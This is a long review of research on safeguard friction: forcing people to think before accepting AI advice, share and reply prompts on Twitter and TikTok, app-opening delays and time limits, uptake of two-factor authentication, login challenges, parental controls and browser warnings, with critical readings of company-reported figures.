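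Forcing people to pay attention to a warning therefore stayed more effective than varying its appearance. However, the repetition in these experiments lasted only minutes, while the students in the app store had three weeks to get used to their warnings. People who retype a line every day might learn to copy it without thinking about its meaning. Participants in the repetition experiments also had nothing to do but respond to dialogs, whereas a developer sees a permission prompt in the middle of other work.

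### Forcing people to think about AI advice

Accepting an AI system's answer without checking it is much like approving a prompt without reading it. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept a wrong answer. One possible remedy, which comes from medicine, is the cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they decide. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in this way to interrupt hasty judgments.

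Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that put a step before an AI system's suggestion. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system, right 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Depending on the design, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. In the comparison conditions, they saw the suggestion at once, and one of these conditions also included a note when the system's confidence was low. Another group had no AI help.

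When the AI system was wrong, participants in the comparison conditions followed its advice on which ingredient to remove 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48%, a small to moderate effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.36), and raised correct choices from 8% to 27% (*d* = 0.66). People who had no AI help got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

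Over all the questions, including those where the AI system was right, people in the forcing conditions chose correctly 57% of the time and those in the comparison conditions 56%, which is not a significant difference. People working alone chose correctly 42% of the time. By a rough calculation from these averages, when the system was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time in the forcing conditions and about 72% in the comparison conditions. The extra thinking seems to have led some people to reject good advice, which may be why forcing did not help overall. Forcing is therefore worthwhile when mistakes from bad advice are much more serious than missed good advice, or when bad advice is common.

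People tended to do best on the questions with wrong advice in the conditions they trusted least and least wanted to use again, though the differences in average ratings were small. On a five-point scale, the forcing designs averaged 3.72 for trust, against 3.91 for the comparison designs, and 3.62 for willingness to use the system often, against 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

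The dislike came mainly from people who enjoy demanding mental work, as measured by a short questionnaire. The forcing designs cut this group's agreement with wrong advice from 77% to 57%, but the group trusted those designs less and was less willing to use them. Among the other half of participants, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, a drop too small to be statistically reliable in a group of that size, and their ratings hardly changed. A company that kept only the designs the first group liked would probably discard the ones that helped that group most.

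### Friction in language model interfaces

Checking text is harder than choosing an ingredient from a list, because text often has no single right answer to compare it with and the mistake may be one sentence in hundreds. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) asked whether cognitive forcing would also work when people use AI-generated text to write something of their own.

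One answer is to have people examine the plan before the text. Many AI tools now list the steps they intend to take, and users seem to look harder at these plans than at single commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra questions about a plan helped people spot its errors. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, participants read an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it, and judged whether the result was ready to use. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

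One group of 45 had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group of 50 had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group of 59 did both, and a control group of 60 only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who imagined a failed step accepted it most often. The difference was statistically significant but small (Cramér's *V* = 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Neither of these groups differed significantly from the people who had just clicked "Proceed", and answering both questions did not clearly help. All four groups reported about the same mental effort.

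Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. Their evidence supports only the claim that it worked better than the other question, and it may not have worked better than no question at all. The simple averages favored the group that looked for assumptions over the control group, but in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, that group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). Each group had about 50 people and the results change with the method of analysis, so the experiment can't settle whether this kind of friction helps.

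The participants' opinions were no better guide. They rated the question about a failed step as more helpful, but the people who answered it let through the most errors, so a company that relied on a user survey to choose between the two questions would have picked the worse one.

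## Randomised tests of nudges and time limits on live platforms

Most participants in the experiments on warnings and AI advice knew they were in a study. Social media companies can test prompts on hundreds of thousands of people who usually don't know they are being studied. What the companies publish about these tests ranges from a full paper to two percentages in a tweet.

### Twitter's prompt to read before sharing

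In June 2020 Twitter began asking some Android users whether they wanted to open an article before retweeting it to their followers. The prompt appeared only if they hadn't opened the link, and they could still share it unread. *Read before you RT* (Wagner, 2020) described the prompt as part of an effort to discourage misinformation.

Three months later, Twitter announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that opening an article before retweeting it rose by 33% (TechRadar, *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*, 2020). Some people decided not to share an article after opening it.

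Both figures are relative increases, so without a starting level they give little indication of how many people read anything. A 33% rise would take the share of retweeters who open the article first from 10% to about 13%, or from 45% to 60%. The Star's *Twitter to prompt users to read an article before they retweet it* reported the first figure as "40% more people", which is a different quantity, because one person can open many articles. Twitter's announcement also left out the sample size, the comparison group, the measurement period and the change in total sharing, so it doesn't establish that the test was randomised.

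When Twitter extended the prompt to everyone, it made it smaller after the first view, "because we get that you get it". The smaller prompt saves users some effort, but the experiments on repeated warnings suggest that it is also easier to overlook, and Twitter published no separate figures for it. The prompt also had false positives, because Twitter could see only whether someone had opened the link in its own app. A person who had read the article in the newspaper got the same prompt as someone who had not read it at all.

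It is unclear whether X, formerly Twitter, still shows the prompt. Elon Musk replied "Great point" when Twitter introduced it, two years before he bought the company. Under Musk, X stopped showing headlines on shared articles in October 2023 (Associated Press, 2023) and had restored them by early January 2024 (Fortune, 2024). During those months, users would have seen a warning that headlines don't tell the full story on posts that showed no headline. In Android Central's *X, formerly Twitter, no longer shows headlines from articles*, Musk explains that X's algorithm gives links less attention because people who click them spend less time on X. A prompt that sends people to other websites works against keeping them on X. Twitter had already dropped a related nudge in December 2020, according to MacRumors' *Twitter Kills Quote Tweet Prompt, Returns Retweet Action to Original Behavior* (2020).

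### Prompts to reconsider replies and shares

Twitter published far more about a prompt aimed at insults. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week randomised test with 219,052 users who had written at least one English reply that a classifier flagged as offensive. When users in the treatment group tried to post such a reply, Twitter showed them their text and let them send, edit or delete it. The control group posted as usual. Outside annotators had earlier judged 95% of a sample of flagged replies to be toxic, so by that standard few prompts were false alarms.

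In Twitter's test, the group assigned to the prompt sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies per person, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. Total replies did not change significantly (201 per person against 199 in the control group), and the sampling error is small enough that a fall of more than about 1% is unlikely.

People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and dropped 9%. The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals and judged 37 less offensive, 60 about as offensive and 3 more offensive. Some people had only replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks. Altogether, about one prompt in six led to a milder reply or no reply at all.

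The overall reduction was smaller than one in six because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. People in the control group each wrote about two replies that qualified for a prompt, but sent about six that the classifier counted as offensive. Twitter limited prompts to two a day per person, which probably explains part of the gap. If prompts appeared for a third of offensive replies and changed a sixth of those, they would remove about 5 or 6% of the total, which is close to the observed reduction.

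As in the laboratory, people responded less to repeated prompts. They cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Regular offenders responded to their first prompt much as occasional ones did. The prompt also seems to have affected what people wrote afterwards, because 12.9% fewer people in the treatment group than in the control group went on to write a fifth offensive reply. The test ended after six weeks, so nobody knows how long this effect lasted.

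All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and Twitter funded the study. They still reported a failed prediction, that prompted users would later delete fewer tweets, and gave enough figures for readers to check the main result. They also noted that Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and other platforms had introduced similar prompts without sharing detailed findings.

TikTok's best-known prompt appears when a viewer tries to share a video that fact-checkers cannot verify. It shows a reminder that the content is unverified, and the viewer can cancel or share anyway. TikTok (2021) reported that viewers in its test shared videos at a 24% lower rate and that likes on the flagged videos fell by 7%. *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok*, by Irrational Labs, the consultancy that helped design the prompt, confirms that the test had a control group. Irrational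 Labs sells this kind of work, so it also gains from a good result.

TikTok's 24% fall in shares isn't directly comparable with Twitter's 6.4% fall in offensive replies, because TikTok counted only shares of flagged videos, whereas Twitter counted all offensive replies, prompted or not. TikTok also tested two prompts together on the same videos, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the extra tap from the effect of the information. Some unverified videos may also turn out to be true, and stopping people from sharing those prevents no harm.

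Accuracy prompts require less of users. A typical prompt has people judge whether a single headline is accurate, in the hope that they will consider accuracy when they next share something. In a Twitter field experiment published in *Nature* in 2021, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as unreliable. Each message asked the user to rate one non-political headline. Over the next 24 hours, these users shared links to news sites of somewhat higher quality. The experiment does not show whether the effect lasted longer than a day or whether a second message would also work.

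Replications have found a modest effect. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated an earlier survey experiment by Pennycook and Rand's group on headlines about COVID-19. They found no effect among the first 701 participants and a small one (*d* = 0.14) after raising the total to 1,583. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that accuracy prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10%. Most of this evidence concerns what people in a survey say they would share, which may differ from what they share on a real platform.

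### Pausing before an app opens

Some people choose to add friction to their own phone use. The app one sec interrupts its users each time they open an app they want to use less, such as Instagram. It plays an animation, six seconds long by default, and then asks whether they want to continue.

The company one sec advertises that its app reduces app use by 57%. The figure comes from a 2023 field study by David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, which followed 280 people for six weeks. Participants turned back at 36% of the interruptions, and their attempts to open the apps fell by 37% from the level of the first week. Together, these amount to about 60% fewer openings (1 − 0.64 × 0.63), roughly in line with the advertised figure. Riedel created the app and Grüning is its lead scientist. The study also compared people only with their own earlier behaviour. Someone who installs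 such an app has probably just resolved to cut down, and might have done so for a while without it.

The same researchers ran an online experiment with 500 people to find out which part of the design mattered. Offering people an explicit chance to turn back reduced their consumption of video clips the most. The delay also reduced it, but a message asking people to deliberate did not.

*Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), from the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, reports a stronger test, with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. They installed a version of the app one sec that only recorded their social media use for the first two weeks. The authority then randomly assigned them to one of three designs for four weeks. One group answered two questions about their motives and feelings every fifth time they opened a social media app. A planning group had to say at every opening how long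 they meant to stay, and got a reminder when the time was up. A waiting group had to pause for six seconds at every opening before choosing whether to continue.

The reflection questions made little difference, perhaps because they appeared so rarely. The other two designs had large effects:

| Change from the first two weeks | Planning | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | −38% | −59% |
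| Average length of a session | +27% | +40% |
| Daily time on social media | −31% | −36% |
| Daily time on TikTok | −39% | −42% |
| *Share of openings at which teenagers turned back* | *22.6%* | *27.6%* |

*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the same experiment, gives slightly larger reductions in total time, of 33.8% for planning and 38.0% for waiting.

The authority had no untreated group, so these percentages compare teenagers with their own first two weeks. The reflection group partly serves as a control. Its members also knew an app was recording them but barely cut down, so the recording alone probably doesn't explain the other results.

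The teenagers in the waiting group turned back at only 27.6% of the interruptions, but their sessions fell by 59%, so most of the reduction must have come from their opening the apps less often. This may explain why total use stayed down for all four weeks even though the share of openings at which people turned back was highest on the first day and then declined. A delay can apparently keep working even when people turn back less often, because they expect it and don't bother to open the app.

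Some of the use may have moved elsewhere. One sec recorded only the phone apps that participants had connected to it, and the authority could not check whether they had connected all of them. It would not have recorded time on a laptop either.

For someone who had spent three hours a day on social media, the six-second wait removed about 65 minutes. Participants' satisfaction with social media, well-being and sense of connection did not change significantly. Ten percent of the waiting group described the experience as negative, often because the pause delayed a quick reply to a friend. A company that sells advertising would have lost more than a third of the time in which it could show ads to such a user.

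*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning et al., 2024) analysed longer records, averaging 13.4 weeks, from 1,039 existing one sec users. Overall, they abandoned 33% of the attempts to open an app that one sec interrupted. Both the number of attempts and the share abandoned fell over time, steeply at first. Some users said they had stopped opening apps out of habit and now did so only with a purpose. Another said the wait had become "just something that I have to do to get into Instagram". The logs can't distinguish deliberate use from habituation to the wait, and they leave out anyone who had already deleted one sec. Even among those who kept it, 27% had stopped using it for two days or more at least once.

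### Limits people choose and limits others choose for them

A time limit takes effect later than a delay, after someone has used an app for a while. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested limits in an experiment with 1,933 participants, which The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) summarises. They gave randomly chosen participants a phone function for setting their own daily limit on each app. Participants usually could not override these limits immediately, but setting them was voluntary and unpaid. Access to the function reduced social media use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, according to the researchers' 2022 paper.

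The three economists used the experiment and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, according to The Hamilton Project. If that estimate is right, the limits removed less than half of the use that people would rather have avoided. The 48-minute estimate depends much more on the model's assumptions than the 22-minute reduction does.

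Softer limits have less effect than strict ones. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes a randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen message when users reach a limit they have set. Participants spent significantly less time on the apps that troubled them most, but became no more confident that they could control their use. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* reports that old habits began to return after a few days with the iPhone's built-in nudges, which people can easily decline. *Before You Scroll Again* (Shahu et al., 2026) cites a review that found strong lockouts more effective than notifications, though the lockouts often frustrated users.

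Teenagers in the Danish planning group set their own time limits but reached them in only about one session in ten, and on average used 27% of the time they had allowed themselves. When the limit expired and the reminder appeared, they stopped 43.5% of the time, almost twice as often as they had turned back at the start. Otherwise they completed a small task, such as tracing a pattern on the screen, and carried on.

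Limits that someone else sets meet more resistance. In May 2026 the British government had a research firm try three restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds for a month. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) found that compliance was lowest with a limit of 15 minutes per app per day. Teenagers complained that it cut off conversations, and they asked parents for exceptions or switched to tablets, laptops and old phones. The pilots can't measure effects, because some families switched from their assigned restriction to another and the evidence consists of interviews. But they illustrate why a limit might reduce an app's recorded use by more than it reduces screen time. The teenagers also had friends without restrictions, which made compliance harder than it would be under a rule for everyone.

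### TikTok's test of its teen limit

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for minors. The results of the company's internal test became public in October 2024, when Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok and failed to properly redact the complaint. According to the Associated Press article *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, teenagers' average use in the test fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a 1.4% reduction that left it 47 minutes over the limit.

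The complaint alleges that TikTok did not count reduced screen time as a measure of success. It lists "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage" first among the measures the company did use. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the limit reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%, and that an executive approved the limit only on condition that it had minimal effect on the company's core metrics. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

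TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, and pointed to its voluntary safeguards. The press accounts do not give the size or length of the test or say how TikTok chose the teenagers. A plaintiff's lawyers also have reason to quote the most damaging lines. The 1.5-minute figure is less likely to be explained by selective quotation, since TikTok could have used a better result in its defence.

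The Danish delay reduced TikTok use by 51 minutes a day, about 34 times as much as TikTok's own time limit did. Part of the difference is because the Danish teenagers had volunteered, but much of it is probably due to the design. The delay appeared every time someone opened the app, whereas TikTok's limit applied only after an hour, and users could easily bypass it or switch it off. Judging by the alleged 10% threshold, TikTok would have wanted to redesign a tool that worked even a third as well as the Danish one. About a year before TikTok introduced its limit, Instagram had raised the shortest daily limit its users could set.

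### Which tests reach the public

A company that runs many tests and publishes only the best results will exaggerate its success, even if it falsifies nothing. Suppose it tests 100 prompts that each truly reduce harmful sharing by 5%, and random variation gives each measurement a standard error of five percentage points. If it announces only results above 10%, it will announce about 16, and their average reduction will be about 12.6%, two and a half times the true effect.

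Chance matters less in very large tests. The standard error in Twitter's reply experiment was only about 1.2 percentage points, so chance cannot explain much of the 6.4%. The greater danger in tests this large is that a company chooses which designs and outcomes to report. Twitter could announce that people opened more articles without disclosing whether they also shared fewer, and outsiders could not tell whether the missing figure was unfavourable or just uninteresting. Contracts can also restrict disclosure. Irrational Labs writes that its account of the TikTok test shares "as much information as we are legally allowed to".

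A company also decides which safeguards to build. If the condition Kentucky describes is typical, and companies approve a safeguard only when it barely affects engagement, most designs that reach users will be weak. Published tests would then suggest that friction has little effect on engagement and isn't very effective as a safeguard, even if stronger designs would work well. This bias understates what friction can achieve, while publishing only good results exaggerates it, so readers can't correct for both by marking down every company figure.

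Independent researchers have less reason than platforms to hide a disappointing result. The Danish authority published the failure of its reflection questions along with the successes, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured total use, which platforms prefer not to reduce. But independent tests are smaller and rely on volunteers, many of whom want to use their phones less. The Danish authority also needed help from one sec's founder and lead scientist to run its experiment. The independent reductions of 16 to 36% in social media time are therefore probably larger than ordinary users would show, and TikTok's 1.4% is probably smaller than a determined company could achieve. A better estimate would require testing an opening delay on randomly chosen users of a platform, which only the platform can do.

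## Usage records: who turns safeguards on, clicks through them or switches them off

Usage records cover people who never volunteered for a study, and they can follow a safeguard for years, while a test on a live platform lasts a few weeks. The most complete records are on two-factor authentication, because several companies first offered it, later turned it on for people who hadn't asked for it, and in some cases eventually required it.

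### Two-factor authentication as an option

Google began offering a second login step on all its accounts in 2011, according to Google's *The past, present and future of authentication*. The Verge's *Over 90 percent of Gmail users still don’t use two-factor authentication* reported that more than 90% of active Gmail accounts still did not use it in January 2018. The Google engineer who disclosed the figure said the company had not made the step compulsory because of usability.

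Twitter's share was smaller still, at 2.6% of active accounts in the second half of 2021, up from 2.5% in the first half, according to X's *Account Security*. X describes this as a 6.3% increase, which is roughly one more account in every 650. These are the latest figures X gives there, and they predate its decision to charge for codes sent by text message.

Price explains little of the reluctance to use a second login factor. Microsoft (2023) reports that only 0.7% of monthly users of its business login service had one in 2017, including factors from other vendors. The company made the feature free for all business customers in 2018, and a year later the share was 1.8%.

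Technical knowledge increased uptake only somewhat. When GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, announced in May 2022 that it would make two-factor authentication compulsory, 16.5% of its active users had it turned on. Among users of npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, the share was 6.44%, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub Issues Compulsory 2FA Transition For Developers* (2022). Someone who breaks into an npm account can add malicious code to every program that uses the account holder's package, so most of the potential harm falls on strangers. The reading rule predicts low uptake in this situation because users weigh only their own loss.

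Surveys show much wider use of two-factor authentication. More than two-thirds of Americans used it in 2021, up from 28% in 2017, according to figures in Dark Reading's *Google Cuts User Account Compromises in Half With Simple Change*. The survey figures and Twitter's records can both be right, since the survey counts people who enter a code because their bank requires it, even if they haven't turned the feature on for Twitter.

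### Two-factor authentication switched on by the company

In 2019 Microsoft began turning on the second factor in every new tenant (one organisation's set of accounts) through a package called security defaults. More than 80% of new tenants have left it on. From 2022 the company extended the package to existing tenants, mostly smaller ones that had never changed their security settings, and more than 94% of those kept it. Use of the second factor across the whole business service rose to above 25%, then to just over 37% by November 2023. Microsoft attributes part of the first rise to changes in working life during the pandemic. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* gives 41% adoption for 2024, though that figure may not cover the same customers.

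The people who type the codes made few of these decisions. An administrator keeps or drops the default for everyone in the organisation, so an opt-out rate of under 20% measures administrators' tolerance. It also counts a firm of five people the same as one of 50,000. The 94% is even weaker evidence of approval, since customers who have never opened their security settings would probably have kept almost any default.

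Microsoft adds that tenants with security defaults have 80% fewer compromises than tenants without them. Tenants without them include organisations that switched the defaults off, and probably many large ones that attract more attacks and write their own rules, so the whole gap can't be due to the second login factor.

In 2021, Google announced a plan to enrol 150 million more consumer accounts in two-step verification automatically by the end of the year and to require it of two million YouTube creators (Mardini and Kim, 2021, *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*). It chose accounts that already had "proper backup mechanisms", so that their owners could get back in if something went wrong. In February 2022, Google reported that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users" (Kim, 2022, *Making you safer with 2SV*).

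Sources disagree about the comparison behind Google's claim that 2-step verification led to 50% fewer account hacks. 9to5Google (2022) reported that the comparison was with people whom Google had not enrolled. But Kim, who directed account security at Google, told Dark Reading that the company had not compared two populations, and that the figure was the improvement users saw once they had the second step. Kim also said it was not "a one-to-one comparison". TechTarget's *Google: 2-step verification led to 50% fewer account hacks* reports that Google did not answer a request for more detail.

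Kim's own description is the better guide, and it makes the 50% a before-and-after comparison. The fall would therefore include any drop in attacks on Google accounts between 2021 and early 2022, whatever the cause. The accounts chosen belonged to people who had already registered a phone number or a second email address. These accounts were probably harder to hack from the start, and Kim expected later groups to gain more. Google did not publish the number of compromised accounts or the length of the two periods.

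The fall is smaller than the 99% that security companies often quote for a second factor, probably in part because Google was already checking suspicious sign-ins on accounts without two-step verification. In 2018 those checks stopped about 92% of hijackings that began with phishing. If eight of every 100 attempts got past them, halving the successes with an extra step would leave four. Some people also turned the step off, but Google published no opt-out rate. TechTarget notes that most users could turn it off and that Google's help forum had many complaints and requests for instructions.

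According to a more recent Google figure, more than 70% of the accounts belonging to its regular users "automatically benefit" from a second factor when Google detects a suspicious sign-in. On other days, most of these people may notice nothing. *Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud* (Upadhyay, 2024) later mentioned "the 70% of Google users benefiting from MFA" (multi-factor authentication) without the condition about suspicious sign-ins. The 70% is not directly comparable with Twitter's 2.6%, because Google imposes an occasional check, while Twitter users chose the setting for themselves.

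### Two-factor authentication as a requirement

In 2013, Microsoft began to require a second factor from everyone with a personal account for services such as Outlook.com, Skype and Xbox. New users have 60 days to register one, after which Microsoft blocks sign-ins until they do. Teams inside the company feared that people would hate the requirement. According to Microsoft, hacking of these accounts fell by more than 80%, and the share of people who regained an account after forgetting the password rose from 16% to more than 90%.

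Microsoft also says that customer retention improved by more than 5%. If so, R in the company's rule, the profit it loses by annoying users, was below zero. But the same policy cut the creation of fake accounts by 99%. Fake accounts tend to become inactive quickly, so having fewer of them could have raised average retention even if no genuine customer stayed longer. Microsoft doesn't say whether it excluded them from the retention figure. The burden was also lighter than a code at every login, because people had to register a phone number or email address but Microsoft could then challenge only the sign-ins that looked suspicious.

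GitHub phased in mandatory two-factor authentication from March 2023. It notified contributors in groups and gave each group 45 days to enrol, according to GitHub's *About mandatory two-factor authentication*. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of those notified in 2023 had enrolled by April 2024. GitHub calls this an "opt-in rate", although enrolment was required. It doesn't say how many of the rest had left and how many had stopped using the account.

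The rule did not cover most GitHub users, only those whose code others depend on. Adoption among all active contributors rose by 54% in relative terms, to about 25% if it started close to the 2022 level of 16.5%.

Apple reported in December 2022 that more than 95% of active iCloud accounts used two-factor authentication, which it had introduced in 2015 and believed to be the most widely used system of its kind (Apple, 2022). Apple's own requirements explain much of this adoption. According to its *iCloud data security overview*, all new accounts must use two-factor authentication, and many features won't work without it.

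| Service | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Optional | 2.6% of active accounts |
| Microsoft business logins, 2017 | Optional | 0.7% of monthly users |
| The same, a year after it became free | Optional | 1.8% of monthly users |
| GitHub, 2022 | Optional | 16.5% of active users |
| Microsoft, new business tenants | On by default | More than 80% of tenants kept it |
| Apple iCloud, 2022 | Required for new accounts | More than 95% of active accounts |
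| GitHub, contributors notified in 2023 | Required | Nearly 95% |
| Microsoft consumer accounts over 60 days old | Required | 100% |

The rows count different things, but the differences between the rules are far too large for the definitions to explain. Microsoft's rows are the most persuasive because they show a single company getting almost no uptake when it offered the feature and high uptake when it didn't wait for customers to ask. People who never switched on a second factor mostly hadn't got round to it or didn't think it was worth an afternoon's setup, rather than being opposed to it.

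Mandatory multi-factor authentication has been slower to reach large business customers. Upadhyay's November 2024 plan was to require it for all Google Cloud users by the end of 2025, including those who sign in through their employer's system. Google Cloud's later schedule starts with resellers' accounts in April 2025 and personal accounts in May 2025, moves to business accounts with a Google password on or after 15 September 2026, and lists employer sign-ins as "to be announced". The company gives no reason for the delay, but locking out a business customer could cost Google a lot of money.

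Microsoft finished applying its multifactor authentication requirement to the administrators' website for Azure, its cloud service, in March 2025. It began extending the requirement to Azure's other tools that October, according to Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*. From February 2027, business users who rely on text messages or phone calls will have to register a passkey, a login method without codes, before they can sign in. Microsoft (2026) states that "there will be no opt-out option" from the prompts to register.

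### Failed challenges and lockouts

Companies hesitate to require a second factor partly because it locks some people out of their own accounts. *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019), a Google post, gives extra friction and the risk of lockout as the reasons for not challenging every sign-in. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone to hand when challenged, and 34% could not recall their second email address.

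Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, provide the fullest evidence in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019). In the summer of 2017 they added a randomly chosen check to 300,000 sign-ins from familiar devices or networks, which Google would normally have let through without one. Only 35% of people passed when the check was a prompt on their phone, and 45% when it was a code sent by text message. Most of the people who failed had skipped the check or given up. Of those who attempted an answer, 93% passed the prompt and 98% typed the right code.

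These pass rates are probably lower than they would be if the check had been real, because a "Skip" button appeared after five seconds and Google let people in whatever they answered. On unfamiliar devices, where the check was real, 62% passed the text-message code.

The researchers also examined real attempts by criminals to get into accounts. The easier a check was for owners, the easier it tended to be for thieves:

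| Check | Owners who passed it on a familiar device | Phishing hijacks it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tap a prompt on the phone | 35% | 99% |
| Type a code from a text message | 45% | 96% |
| Name the place of the last sign-in | 62% | 10% |
| Give the phone number on file | 64% | 26% |

A thief who has tricked someone into revealing a password can usually trick them into revealing a phone number on the same page. The phone itself is harder to steal from a distance, but attackers targeting a specific person still defeated text-message codes 24% of the time and phone prompts 10% of the time.

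Failing once seldom meant losing the account. Doerfler and colleagues followed sign-ins for a month and looked at whether people got in during the same session, and whether they got in within a week:

| Type of sign-in | Same session | Within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Password only, familiar device | 89.5% | 95.8% |
| Two-factor authentication, familiar device | 88.2% | 98.4% |
| Suspicious sign-in, with a challenge | 47.8% | 97.3% |
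| Account recovery | 49.7% | 93.8% |

On these figures, people with two-factor authentication had no more trouble than people with only a password. But they had chosen it, or at least knew to expect it, and many kept their phone nearby for that reason. Google later enrolled 150 million users automatically, including people without that preparation, and has published no comparable table for them. Doerfler and colleagues also warn that the figures don't measure lockouts directly, because some people rarely sign in and some of the suspicious sign-ins really were hijackers. A delay of up to a week can also cause serious problems, for example for a traveller who needs a boarding pass from an email.

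Good preparation seems to reduce the trouble. GitHub expected more requests for help as enrolment grew, but support tickets about two-factor authentication fell by a third, which it credits to research and design work before the launch. As one measure, GitHub asked users 28 days after setup to confirm that their second factor still worked. It says this helped 25% of users who had made a mistake or lost a factor to repair their accounts. Its wording does not make clear whether that is a quarter of everyone who enrolled or a quarter of those with a problem. If it is everyone, many people were at risk of being locked out within a month of setup.

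### Parental controls

A parent has to set up parental controls, and the teenager usually has to accept them. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More* (2026) says that the number of American teenagers under parental supervision has "more than doubled" in a year, and presents this as a sign that families find the tools useful. It gives no starting number, so the share of teenagers supervised could have risen from about 1% to 2% or from about 20% to 40%.

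Older figures are nearer the low end. In January 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that fewer than 10% of Instagram's teenage users had supervision switched on at the end of 2022. That month Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that Snapchat had about 20 million US teenage users and that about 400,000 had linked their account to a parent's. That is 2%, close to the share of Twitter users with two-factor authentication.

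Some of the growth in Meta's count of supervised teens may come from families who wanted fewer restrictions. Instagram now puts teenagers in a "13+" content setting by default, and they need a parent's permission to loosen it. According to Meta, a parent can give that permission only after switching supervision on. A 15-year-old who wants the looser setting therefore has a reason to ask for supervision, and would then be counted as a supervised teen.

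The default restrictions have reached far more people than supervision has. TIME reported Meta's announcement that it had placed hundreds of millions of minors in Teen Accounts, its more restricted accounts. That figure measures how widely the restrictions formally remain in place, but not how much they reduced the harmful material those teenagers saw.

Even less usage data is public for AI chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Five months later, its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figure for how many families used them, although it put ChatGPT's total audience at more than 900 million people a week. OpenAI was defending lawsuits over users' mental health at the time, and a high uptake figure would have helped it defend itself publicly, but it may have had other reasons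 to publish little during litigation.

### Browser warnings

A login challenge stops anyone who can't answer it, but a browser warning leaves the decision to the user. Akhawe and Felt counted more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in the spring of 2013. Users clicked through them at very different rates:

| Warning about | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on the site | 7.2% | 23.2% |
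| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In these records, more than three-quarters of each browser's users turned back when warned about malware or phishing. This contradicts the conclusion many researchers had drawn from laboratory studies, that people ignore browser warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were usually right because the browsers based them on a list of sites that Google had identified as dangerous. Certificate warnings mostly had harmless causes, such as careless website owners. People heeded the accurate warnings far more often, as the reading rule predicts, though they had no accuracy figures to consult.

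The difference in click-through rates between the browsers' certificate warnings has more to do with design than with users' characters. Firefox made people click several times to continue, and by default it saved the exception. Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. A browser that doesn't save exceptions will record a higher click-through rate for the same behaviour, as the earlier example of the two websites showed.

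Google later changed both the warning and the number of false alarms. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested a version that made the option to return to safety prominent and put the link to continue behind a button marked "Advanced". The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, but users understood the danger no better than before, which the researchers counted as a failure.

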